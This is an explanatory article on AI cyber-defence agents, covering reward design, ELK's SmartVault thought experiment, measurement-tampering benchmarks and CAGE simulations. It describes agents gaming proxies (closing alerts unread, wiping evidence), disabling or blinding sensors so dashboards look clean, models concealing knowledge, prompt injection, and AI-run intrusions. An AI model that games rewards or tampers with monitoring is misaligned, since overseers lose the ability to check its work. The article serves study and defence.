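# How AI security agents can fail when they act on human priorities against AI attackers

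## What AI security agents do and how they are told what matters

An AI security agent is an AI system that defends a computer network by taking actions itself, such as dismissing an alert, cutting a machine off from the network, or changing a program's code to remove a flaw. A system that only advises a human analyst is not an agent in this sense. Many current agents use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to choose the next step, and connect it to tools that search records and issue commands. An agent's operator is the person or organisation it acts for. Its stated priorities are what the operator has told it to protect and to avoid, and they may be a written instruction, a rule or a numerical reward.

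Much of this work belongs to the security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) puts the worldwide shortage of security workers at close to four million, and gives it as one reason organisations are adopting AI-assisted tools so quickly.

### One alert, from detection to repair

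Suppose a company processes card payments. At 2:10 a.m., an account that exists only to run nightly backups signs in to a payment server and starts a script that lists the network's administrators. Detection happens when monitoring software on the server matches this activity to a pattern of suspicious behaviour and raises an alert.

Triage sorts alerts into those to investigate and those to dismiss. An alert might come from an engineer testing the backup system or from someone who has stolen the account's password. If the triage analyst mistakes a harmless test for an attack, that is a false positive, and it wastes some working time. Mistaking an attack for a test is a false negative, and the intruder continues while nobody investigates.

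Investigating means trying to establish where the sign-in came from, what else the account accessed that night, and whether the firm that supplies the backup software changed anything. This information is spread across different logs, some of which may be missing, so an investigation usually produces a best but incomplete account of what happened.

Containment cuts off a machine, account or network so that an intruder cannot go further. Disabling the backup account also stops the night's backups, and isolating the server stops some customers from paying. Repair then removes whatever the intruder left behind, closes the flaw that let them in, replaces stolen passwords and restores the service.

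The US National Institute of Standards and Technology divides the same work into six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover). Lazer and colleagues report a proposal by Oesch and others to build a separate agent for each function, or for a small part of one. A narrow agent is easier to train because it has fewer actions to choose from, and human teams already divide their work in a similar way.

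Mistakes are also harder to correct in some stages than in others. Triage and investigation can catch an error made in detection, but no later stage can catch one made in containment or repair. Taking the payment server offline stops payments immediately, and a technician who wipes its disk destroys the record of the break-in.

### Fixed automation, agents and levels of autonomy

Security teams automated parts of this work long before language models. A typical script isolates a laptop whenever its sensor reports known malware, then opens a ticket. The same input always produces the same response, and anyone who reads the script can predict what it will do.

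An agent gets a goal and chooses its own steps. According to Lazer and colleagues, classical monitoring compares a fixed stream of data with fixed thresholds, while agentic monitoring remembers earlier events, widens its search to related users and machines, and fetches more logs when an early sign looks worth following. In the payment example, a script would flag the sign-in, but an agent might go on to discover that the same account had reached two other servers that nobody had told it to check.

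*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes limited human supervision in its definition of an agentic system. Such a system receives a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into smaller tasks, acts through tools, observes the results and revises its plan. It repeats this until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition, and people check it far less often than it acts. Under this definition, a system that waits for a human decision at every step is hardly agentic.

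Lazer and colleagues set out five levels of autonomy. The right-hand column below applies each to the payment alert.

| Level | What the system does | With the payment alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0, static inference | Gives one fixed response to one request | Scores the sign-in as suspicious |
| 1, assistive | Follows an explicit instruction in a single step | Summarises a log that an analyst supplies |
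| 2, tool-assisted | Uses tools according to preset logic | Fetches the account's history and drafts a report |
| 3, semi-agentic | Plans, acts and revises with little oversight | Chooses which machines to examine and isolates the server |
| 4, fully agentic | Plans, acts and learns continuously | Searches for intruders unasked and rewrites its own detection rules |

This scale combines how freely a system plans with how little people supervise it, but operators can set the two separately. For example, an agent might investigate freely but need a person's approval to isolate anything. Operators can allow a system only to advise, to act once a person approves, to act immediately and report so that a person can reverse the action, or to act without asking or reporting. One agent can have different permissions for different actions, so it might close routine alerts on its own but ask before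 it touches a payment server.

Syed and colleagues propose setting safeguards according to the likely consequences of failure. Their top tier, for irreversible harm, includes critical infrastructure, while management of financial accounts is one tier down, among harms that are serious but recoverable. This is sensible, but a single security agent's actions can fall into different tiers. It can isolate a server, which a technician can undo, and within the same minute permanently overwrite the server's memory. Permissions probably need to depend more on the action than on the industry.

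### What AI attackers could do by late 2026

The speed of attackers gives operators a strong reason to grant the wider permissions. On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation warned about a tool called ARTEX. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes it as open-source software for penetration testing, the practice of breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies were already circulating freely.

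According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, ARTEX is a harness that gives an outside language model a command shell, a shared record of discoveries, and a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. The attacker states a goal in ordinary language and the agents turn it into commands. In the attacker-controlled copies that researchers examined, the most common models came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, low price, and lack of visible guardrails when the attacker presents the job as a penetration test.

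Anthropic had reported the first large AI-orchestrated attack a year earlier. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's model Claude to target about 30 organisations, and the model carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. In March 2026, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) still described only early experiments with agents, limited by poor reliability and not yet at scale. By late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups and described them as using the tool to speed up existing workflows for reconnaissance, attacks on credentials and the exploitation of web applications.

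The clearest example of this speed-up is the campaign of a China-linked group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda. Over 11 days from 17 October, a single ARTEX controller directed attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports an estimate by Adam Meyers, the company's head of counter-adversary operations, that an attacker typing by hand issued up to 40 commands an hour, while the rate with ARTEX could pass 1,500. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of the victims but believes with moderate confidence that about 140 organisations were compromised.

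Some reported figures are less certain than they appear. The FBI's original text stated that a compromise of customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a backup service, had "enabled access to" more than 2,250 downstream organisations. The copy published six days later in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) refers instead to attempted sign-ins, a much weaker claim. Stanton (2026) points out in *What is ARTEX?*, written for *Newsweek*, that no evidence connected ARTEX with the string of American outages that made headlines the same week. People also still direct these operations. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group told iTnews that there is no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement. That may be true of criminals and spies, but the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came from OpenAI's own agents during an evaluation.

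Waiting for human approval gives attackers more time to act. If an agent must wait fifteen minutes for a person to approve containment, an attacker working by hand can run at most ten more commands, while one working at ARTEX's higher rate can run 375. The FBI reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access (the powers of an administrator) in under three hours, leaving little time for a coordinated response. The bureau's own cyber strategy, quoted by CyberScoop, promises rapid adoption of agentic AI and refers to patterns that no human analyst could process at the required pace.

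The FBI's document shows some limits to the case for delegation. ARTEX produces heavy traffic that may well set off alerts. Ordinary endpoint protection (security software on individual machines) blocked several of its attempts to reach the servers that control a Windows network. Much of the advice that followed, such as listing every internet-facing application and trimming permissions, is work to finish before an attack, at human speed. The speed of attackers is a good reason to delegate triage and short, reversible containment, but a weaker reason to let an agent rewrite production code unsupervised.

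### Three ways to state a priority

Suppose the payment company hands its defence to an agent, with the priority "keep the payment system safe". What the agent receives depends on the form in which the company expresses that priority.

When the sentence is used as a written instruction, a language model receives it more or less unchanged and has to interpret what "safe" covers. The instruction doesn't mention availability, and a payment system that is switched off is safe from thieves even though customers can't use it. It doesn't mention evidence either, so an agent may erase the intruder's programs along with the only proof of what they did. It also doesn't mention other people's systems, such as those of the backup supplier whose account the intruder is using.

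The obvious remedy is to add instructions, such as to keep payments running, preserve the logs and leave other firms' machines alone. Each one helps, but as they accumulate they start to conflict, as the FBI's guidance on ARTEX does. *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Soha, reports that the bureau advises organisations to preserve sign-in records and technical evidence without delaying urgent containment, and to revoke credentials only after securing the evidence. An experienced responder can work with that. But if the stolen credential is the intruder's only way in, revoking it is the urgent containment, and an agent that takes both clauses literally cannot satisfy them unless someone specifies which takes priority.

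A rule removes the need for interpretation. The company might write a rule that isolates any payment server that contacts an address not on the approved list. Its staff can test this in advance, and the agent cannot reason its way to an exception. But a rule covers only the circumstances its author anticipated. If the company's bank moves to a new address on a busy Friday, the rule takes every payment server offline in turn. An intruder who arrives through an approved partner never triggers the rule, and the FBI has observed such routes, including stolen vendor credentials and trust relationships between cloud accounts. The rule's author could add a minimum number of servers to keep running, or a step that copies a server's memory before isolating it, but only after recognizing the need.

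A numerical reward is the usual form where developers train an agent by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The agent receives a score at each step and learns to act so that the total is as high as possible. Let *c* be the number of payment servers that an intruder controls in a given hour. A first attempt at the reward for that hour is

*r* = −10*c*

The best possible score is zero, and an agent can guarantee it by shutting down every server at the outset. So the designers add a charge for lost service, with *d* as the number of servers offline:

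*r* = −10*c* − *d*

These two weights determine how readily the agent takes servers offline, a policy question that the company may never have discussed. Suppose the agent estimates a probability *p* that an intruder controls a certain server, and suppose isolating the server for an hour would end the intruder's control at once. Isolating it loses 1 point, while leaving it alone loses 10*p* points on average, so the agent scores better by isolating the server whenever *p* is above 0.1. When *p* is just above 0.1, about nine in ten of the servers it isolates will be clean. That may be the right tradeoff for a bank under attack but is a strange one for a quiet day, and the threshold is the same in both cases.

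The formula leaves out evidence, so the agent gains nothing by preserving it. If wiping and reinstalling a server takes twenty minutes, and keeping it isolated while analysts copy its memory takes three hours, the agent loses a third of a point for wiping and three points for waiting. An agent that learns from this reward will learn to wipe. The formula also leaves out other people's systems, so the score improves when an intruder moves from the payment servers to systems belonging to the company's customers.

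On a live network, nobody knows *c*. The company can count only what its sensors report, and that count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the operator wants. "Alerts closed" is a common proxy for "intrusions stopped", and an agent can raise it by closing alerts without investigating them. Syed and colleagues list the general form of this failure, in which an agent marks a task as complete without having solved it.

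Attackers have to state priorities for their agents too. Amazon captured the working records of ARTEX agents on decoy systems in October and early November 2026. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes the operators' instructions, which included a fixed order of countries, a preference for companies' live sites over personal projects, and a ban on targeting mainland China and government domains. The records also contained the agents' claims of success, which Amazon could not verify for systems outside its own monitoring. A badly worded instruction matters less to a criminal, who can move on to another target, than to the payment company, which has only one payment system.

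### Four sources of failure

Delegated defence can go wrong at four points, and each calls for a different remedy.

The goal may be stated wrongly. The agent then satisfies the instruction, rule or reward it was given but does something the operator did not want, as with the agent that wipes servers to save points. Better detection will not fix this, and a more capable agent may make matters worse by finding the easiest way to satisfy the stated goal sooner. When the goal is given in language, it can be hard to tell whether the person wrote the instruction badly or the model misread it. Syed and colleagues mention an agent that deletes files still in use because they match the word "old". The practical answer is probably to correct both the instruction and the model.

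The agent may also have a sound goal but misjudge the facts. For example, it might decide that the backup account belongs to an engineer running a test and close the alert. Human analysts make the same mistake, but an agent's error can affect more of its later actions before anyone notices, because the agent issues a command based on the false belief and then keeps assuming it is true in the steps that follow.

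Attackers can cause such errors on purpose. They choose the file names, log entries and emails that a security agent reads, and in prompt injection they plant text there that the model takes for an instruction. After a year of staged attacks, Microsoft (2026) added seven kinds of failure to its list of agent failures. One is supply chain compromise, in which an outside plug-in or prompt template carries plain-language instructions that alter the agent's behaviour without changing any program code. A simpler method is to use machines that the security agent does not monitor. One of Vapor Panda's operators told the ARTEX agents to find Windows machines that lacked CrowdStrike's sensor, and a security agent that relies on that sensor would receive no data from those machines.

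The fourth source of failure is misplaced human trust. A supervisor who has approved thirty sensible requests to isolate a machine may approve the thirty-first without reading it. This is called over-reliance, or automation bias, and it means accepting a system's output with less checking than its error rate warrants. The agent's mistake comes from one of the other three sources, and over-reliance keeps the supervisor from catching it.

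Published taxonomies classify these failures differently. One scheme for defensive agents sorts them purely by cause into natural failures, which come from the model's limits, system failures, which come from poor design and engineering, and adversarial failures, which an attacker causes. Breaches of law form a separate layer, as a possible consequence of any of the three. Most of the four sources fit this scheme. Misjudged facts are largely natural failures, ambiguous goals are system failures, and interference is adversarial by definition. Sorting by cause helps identify who can fix the problem, but it can be hard to do during an incident because a model's spontaneous error and one induced by an attacker may look identical in the logs.

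Problems of human trust are hard to place in classifications of failure. A scheme based on causes can put over-reliance under the limits of the model and the bypassing of human approval under attacks, but this leaves no category for the supervisor's own part in the failure. Syed and colleagues sort failures by the kind of trustworthiness that each one damages (safety, alignment, transparency, privacy or governance). The supervisor has only a minor place in their scheme, where overconfident outputs contribute to automation bias and approval fatigue is a known weakness of designs that keep a person in the loop.

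*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) focuses instead on the person using the agent. From 695 documented incidents with deployed agents of all sorts, it derives 12 ways in which the interaction between user and agent fails. All 12 occurred at both of the autonomy levels the paper compares, although lower autonomy changed the form of a failure, its reach and whether anyone could undo it. Incident reports leave out the occasions on which an approval step worked, so they can't be used to estimate how many failures such a step prevents. But because every type of failure also occurred at the lower level, a payment company that makes its agent ask before isolating a server still has to find out whether the person on the night shift has enough information to know when to refuse.

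## A thought experiment: an AI guards a vault and its cameras

The person on the night shift sees the payment network only through a dashboard, and the agent whose requests they approve may be able to change what the dashboard shows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this problem with a diamond in place of the network. The report was published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of keeping very capable AI systems honest.

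### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators (locks, motors and other devices that act on the room). Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't operate the actuators well enough to stop an expert burglar, so an AI system operates them.

The system chooses its actions in three steps. A predictor uses the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict the video the camera would record next. A human evaluator watches predicted videos and judges whether the outcome looks good, and a second model learns to imitate those judgements so that the system can rate more videos than anyone could watch. A planner then searches many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video is rated highest.

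The owner can understand a simple plan, such as locking a door when someone approaches. But the best plan may consist of thousands of small movements that make no sense to a human observer. The owner can still benefit from such plans by judging them on their predicted outcome, but might then also accept plans that improve the video without protecting the diamond. The vault's machinery might place a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, or let a burglar do so. It might also swap the diamond for a glass copy.

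Suppose that if the planner guards the vault honestly, the camera shows a diamond in 95% of predicted futures, because a few burglars are too skilled to stop. If it puts a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the camera shows one in 99%. The planner chooses the photograph because that plan scores higher, even if it has no aim of deceiving the owner.

The evaluator can't correct this, because their rating, *h*(*v*, *a*), depends only on the video, *v*, and what they understand of the plan, *a*. If a future where the diamond is safe and a future where it has been stolen have the same *v* and *a*, they get the same rating. Training on these ratings therefore can't teach a model to prefer the first future to the second. More ratings don't help, since each has the same limitation.

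Searching for a plan that produces a good video also weakens the video as evidence. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* compares this to the Fermat test, a quick check that every prime passes and almost every other large number fails. A few non-primes, the Carmichael numbers, pass it too. A random number that passes is very probably prime, but a search for a number that passes and also has some property rare among primes may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a picture of a diamond in an ordinary building is good evidence that the diamond is there, but it is much weaker evidence if a planner has searched thousands of plans for one that produces the picture.

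### Two ways to answer the owner's question

To correctly predict that the camera will still show the diamond after a theft, a predictor has to keep track of the photograph over the lens, since the diamond is no longer there to film. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. The system's internal calculations represent and depend on it, but the output doesn't reveal it. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means training the system to report it. If the owner could ask whether the diamond is in the vault and get an answer based on those calculations, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

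The obvious method is to give the predictor a second output, the reporter, which answers questions in words. People train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope it will also answer correctly in hard ones. Two very different reporters would do well in that training.

The direct translator converts the predictor's internal description into human terms. If the predictor records what occupies each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond. The human simulator uses only the predicted video and the actions, and answers with what a person who saw them would believe. The table compares their answers to the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

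| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The burglar leaves empty-handed | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The burglar takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| The burglar covers the lens clumsily and takes the diamond | A photograph with a visible edge | No | No | No |
| The burglar covers the lens perfectly and takes the diamond | The diamond | None, or a mistaken "yes" | No | Yes |

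Both reporters match the label in the first three cases, so both get a perfect score. They give different answers only in the last case, which the owner can't label reliably. Leaving that case out of the training data keeps their scores equal. Including it is worse, because a deceived evaluator would write "yes" and training would penalise the direct translator for its correct answer.

### A clean dashboard and a clean network

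For the payment company, the diamond corresponds to a network free of intruders and the camera to the dashboard that collects the sensors' readings. The agent considers several responses to the suspicious sign-in, which are judged by an analyst reading the dashboard or by a numerical reward computed from the same readings. Expelling the intruder clears the alerts, but so does adding the intruder's script to the list of programs that the sensors ignore, or restarting a sensor with its log forwarding switched off. Administrators make these changes for good reasons, such as silencing a faulty alarm, so even someone who reads the command may see nothing wrong. A tired supervisor would miss more, but even the SmartVault's attentive evaluator can't tell from the camera whether the diamond is still there.

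An intruder can also make a system look more secure than it is, and ELK offers less help there. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) describes such an attack on an agent that forecasts electricity demand. The attacker wants to shift the agent's estimate while the explanations people receive continue to describe normal operation. It can alter meter readings but can't reach the agent's model or the language model that writes the explanations. For ten time steps, each false reading differs from the true one by 600 megawatts, about one and a half times the agent's average forecasting error of 403 megawatts. A much smaller shift would be indistinguishable from noise, and a much larger one would set off a simple threshold alarm.

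A direct translator attached to this agent would accurately report the agent's false estimate. Eliciting a model's knowledge exposes tampering only when the model's own calculations have detected it.

### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test each remedy in a game where a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible situation in which it would still produce the human simulator. One coherent situation, even an unlikely one, defeats the method, because they want a method that keeps working however capable the system becomes. Their counterexamples show that a remedy could fail, but not how often it would.

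Several remedies are meant to improve the labels. In one, a trusted person operates the vault, tampers with the camera in a way that would fool a colleague, and then labels the case truthfully. A reporter that imitates the colleague would get such cases wrong. But a reporter that imitates a more careful colleague, who checks for every trick a person could devise, would get them right and still miss a trick based on physics nobody knows.

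AI assistants could perhaps teach people that physics, but doing so may take too much computing. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computing than training one that can also explain the folding, so with equal computing the predictor could stay ahead of what people understand. Under a more radical proposal, people would adopt whichever model of the world best predicts the videos. That model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, and then people could predict every pixel and still not know whether the diamond was there.

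Other remedies leave the labels unchanged and penalise features that the human simulator is likely to have. The simulator must contain a model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. However, the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning doesn't. The penalty would then favour the simulator once the predictor was large enough. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness but looks more promising, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that it would work with cleverly chosen training questions.

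Timing might also reveal the simulator. The predictor can often compute that the burglar takes the diamond before it computes what the rest of the video shows, so trainers could penalise reporters that rely on late results. This penalty fails if the burglar rigs the camera perfectly before deciding whether to steal. The owner's future belief is then settled before the diamond's fate, so the simulator can answer first.

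In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. One winner, Sam Marks, imagined a burglar who raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until the movement fits between two frames. The direct translator gives almost the same answer for each attempt, while the human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe" at the first attempt that the camera misses. Trainers could penalise such jumps. But a predictor might store its facts in something like sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the internal state but greatly changes the world it describes, and then the direct translator's answers would jump too.

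The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later changed its approach. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using cases without tampering to find the normal reason why the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond, then checking whether the same reason applies in a new case. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable object, but after a perfect swap it stays the same because a burglar copied the object's appearance. The owner would only need to notice that the usual explanation no longer applied, without asking the system anything. However, ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" for a network's behaviour, and thought there was a good chance that finding such explanations would be impossible.

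### Experiments on tampered measurements

Many of the counterexamples assume that a network learns to imitate a person more easily than it learns to translate. That may be false for real models, and ARC saw very little reason to expect it to be true in small artificial worlds. Experiments can at least show whether detection works under mild conditions.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing methods of detecting such tampering. It defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where all the measurements sometimes pass even though the outcome is bad. The task is to detect these false successes without using any correct labels for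 the untrusted part.

One dataset turns the vault into short computer programs. Each begins with a list that contains a diamond object, and then a "protector" and a "robber" take several actions. Three measurements check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector rewrites the shine and description checks so that they always pass, and the robber then replaces the diamond with a rock of equal hardness. The training set has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, and 10% of the untrusted programs are fake successes.

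One technique for detecting tampering learns from attempts that only partly succeeded. When one measurement passes and another fails, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. Roger and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise these disagreements from a language model's internal state, then applied it to cases where all the measurements passed.

| Collection | What the measurements check | Training examples | Result |
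|---|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | Whether the diamond is still there | 25,000 in each of 8 variants | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Whether the money is in the bank | 3,825 | The disagreement technique did best but was far from perfect |
| Text edited under conditions | Whether one condition held | 5,313 | The disagreement technique beat the baselines but not a detector trained on true labels |
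| Computer functions with tests | Whether the function is correct | 113,560 | No technique beat the simplest baselines |

The vault result is hard to interpret because the paper's discussion section describes the best techniques as almost matching a detector trained on true labels, while its results section describes none as coming close. The story results show more clearly the danger of training a reporter only on easy cases. Some detectors trained only on the trusted stories did worse than chance on the untrusted ones, so they tended to rate fake successes above real ones.

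The conditions also favored the detectors, because the researchers planted the tampering themselves and no system was trying to evade detection. In the last two collections, tampering never left strong evidence after a failed attempt, which may explain some of the weak results.

Researchers have since studied "quirky" models, trained to give systematically wrong answers when a cue such as the name Bob appears in the prompt. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes a detector that learns the normal pattern of internal activity from easy questions under the name Alice, then tries to distinguish hard questions under Bob's name from hard ones under Alice's. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many such detectors. Some separated the two groups well on particular tasks, but none worked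 across all models and tasks. The researchers suggest that the methods may suit low-stakes uses, which would exclude defending a payment network.

Asking a model directly whether something is wrong can fail even when its internal state has registered the problem. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered the output of 19 language models while each was writing an answer. Every model assigned lower probability to the text that followed, a sign that it had registered the change, but almost none could report what had happened. When a model did mention an oddity, it invented an innocent cause, such as a typo or a joke. A security agent with the same weakness could explain away a sign of interference that its own calculations had picked up.

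Auditors have had more success with indirect methods. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The best way to extract the secret was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. *Seamless Deception* (2026) asks models for short stories unrelated to the secret and trains a classifier to recognise concealing models by their prose, but according to its subtitle, larger models conceal knowledge better.

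*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that researchers tested earlier elicitation techniques on models that were not built to resist them, which weakens much of this evidence. Success against a model that hides one planted fact is encouraging, but it is weak support for trusting an agent that benefits when the dashboard shows no problems.

### The case for many independent sensors

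A security engineer may find the single camera unrealistic, since real networks have sensors on individual machines, traffic records, sign-in logs and outside parties who complain when something goes wrong. Fooling all of them at once is much harder than covering one lens, and the disagreement technique suggests that an attacker who fools only some of them can leave useful evidence.

Christiano and colleagues agree that independent sensors are worth having, but would not rely on them because a sufficiently capable system might defeat them all. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* adds that a system could find hidden sensors or infer them from the owner's past actions. The human simulator would then predict what a person would conclude from all the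 readings together. ARC concedes that extra sensors and experiments may work as hoped in practice.

For today's security agents, the engineer is probably right, as long as the sensors are independent. If three sensors each miss one intrusion in ten and their failures are unrelated, all three miss one in a thousand. But if a single administrator account controls all three, anyone who holds it can disable them all at once, and the second and third sensors add little protection. A defensive agent may well hold such an account, because it needs broad permissions to isolate machines and change settings.

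*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for AI systems in general. It calls a failure evaluation-blind when none of the measurements in use can detect it. Such a failure stays hidden until someone adds a monitor, visible harm occurs elsewhere, or a person inspects the outputs directly. The paper proposes adding sensors and treating errors in the measuring equipment as seriously as errors in the system itself.

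The payment company could copy its network traffic to a store that the agent has no permission to alter, and have an analyst examine a few machines directly each week. Christiano and colleagues count a human inspector as one more sensor, and in their worst case the SmartVault incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself. The analyst's check would also lose its independence if the analyst read only the agent's incident summary.

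## A simulated network: defenders trained by reward in the CAGE challenges

A simulated network avoids the SmartVault's central difficulty because the simulator records which machines the attacker controls. It can compute the defender's score directly from that record, without relying on a camera or dashboard that could be deceived. If a high-scoring defender still does something its operator wouldn't want, the most likely cause is therefore the scoring rule.

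The CAGE challenges (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) are public contests in which a software defender protects a simulated network from a scripted attacker. The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership between five English-speaking countries, runs them. The first contest began in August 2021 and the second, CAGE 2, ran from April to July 2022, according to TTCP's *cage challenge*. CAGE 4, in 2024, had a larger network and a team of defenders.

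Most entrants used reinforcement learning to train the defender's policy, its rule for choosing the next action. Training can take millions of steps and many disastrous mistakes, so it happens in a simulator.

### The network and the defender's choices

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes CAGE 2 from the organisers' perspective. The network supports a factory and has three zones. The first has five user machines, the second has three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine, and the third has three operational hosts and the operational server, which the factory can't run without. The attacker starts with a permanent foothold on one user machine and tries to reach and disrupt the operational server.

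At each step the defender picks one of 145 actions, most of which pair a type of action with a particular machine. It can analyse a machine to check for an intruder, and it can remove an intruder who has not yet gained administrator access. Once the intruder has that access, removal fails and the defender has to restore the machine to a known clean state. It can also set up a decoy, a fake service that wastes the attacker's time. Simulated employees use the network too, and *Beyond CAGE* (2022) notes that their activity produces false positives.

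CAGE 2 has three scripted attackers. B-line is given the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server, Meander explores each zone thoroughly before moving on, and Sleep does nothing. The organisers ran each entry for 1,000 episodes (complete games) against each attacker at lengths of 30, 50 and 100 steps. Almost every entry got the maximum score of zero against Sleep, so the defenders had learned not to restore machines without cause. Over 100 steps, one of the best entries lost about 14 points against B-line and 17 against Meander, while one of the weakest lost about 24 against B-line and 68 against Meander.

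### The reward, and when it pays to leave an intruder alone

The reward in CAGE 2 consists entirely of penalties. Kiely and colleagues give the formula. The Alan Turing Institute's developer guide, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *cyborg_plus_plus*, lists matching values for each type of machine.

| What happens during a step | Penalty |
|---|---|
| The attacker holds a user machine or operational host | 0.1 for each |
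| The attacker holds an enterprise server or the operational server | 1 for each |
| The defender restores any machine | 1 |
| The attacker disrupts the operational server | 10 |
| The defender analyses, removes, sets a decoy or waits | 0 |

The permanent foothold carries no penalty, since the defender can't remove it. According to the guide, the penalty of 10 recurs at every step until the defender restores the operational server.

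Suppose an intruder has administrator access to a user machine. Leaving the intruder there carries a penalty of 0.1 for each remaining step, while restoring the machine carries a single penalty of 1. A defender that considers only these two penalties will restore the machine if more than ten steps remain and leave the intruder in place if fewer than ten remain. With eight steps left, for example, it will leave the intruder, because the penalty is 0.8 instead of 1.

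The intruder can also return from its permanent foothold. An attacker who already knows the machine may need only two steps to retake it, one to break in and one to gain administrator access. If the machine stays clean for three steps, restoring it avoids a loss of 0.3 points but incurs a 1-point penalty, even in the middle of a long episode.

The calculation changes if the machine leads to a server. With eight steps left, suppose that restoring the machine would lower by *p* the probability that the intruder captures an enterprise server and holds it for the last four steps. Leaving the intruder alone then has an expected penalty of 0.8 + 4*p*, so restoring is better if *p* is above 0.05. If the danger is instead a single disruption of the operational server, the expected penalty is 0.8 + 10*p*, and restoring is better if *p* is above 0.02. The reward table doesn't need a separate entry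 for machines that lead to servers, because a defender that maximises its total score can learn the importance of these machines from the penalties that follow.

This reward doesn't penalize damage an intruder would do after the episode ends, so the defender can't learn from it that an intruder still matters then. This is reward misspecification, where a reward ranks outcomes differently from how the operator who wrote it would. If a defender learned to stop restoring machines near the end, that would be specification gaming, which means earning a high score in a way that satisfies the rule but defeats its purpose. A simple policy would have trouble learning to do this, because the standard CAGE 2 observation contains 52 values describing the machines and no clock. The published summaries of the entrants' actions are too coarse to show whether any defender did.

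### Simple and complicated rewards

The penalties in CAGE 2 also determine how bad each outcome is relative to the others. Ten steps with an intruder on a user machine carry the same penalty as one restoration, and ten restorations carry the same penalty as one disruption of the factory. Designers choose such numbers by judgement. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) tested whether defenders do better without most of them.

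They compared dense rewards, which adjust the score for many states and actions, with sparse rewards, which respond only to one or two important outcomes. They used two simulators, Yawning Titan, with a chain of 2 to 50 machines and an attacker whose attacks never fail, and MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2, with the B-line attacker. They trained 25 defenders for each setting and tested each for 1,000 episodes. To compare defenders trained on different rewards, they counted the compromised machines at each step, including any the defender cleaned before the step ended.

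| Reward | Compromised machines, Yawning Titan | Compromised machines, MiniCAGE | MiniCAGE, worst 5% of cases | Disruptions of the operational server per MiniCAGE episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive: +1 for a clean network | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| Sparse positive and negative: also −1 for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 |
| Sparse negative: only −1 for the worst outcome | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 |
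| Complex dense: penalties for machines and actions | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 |

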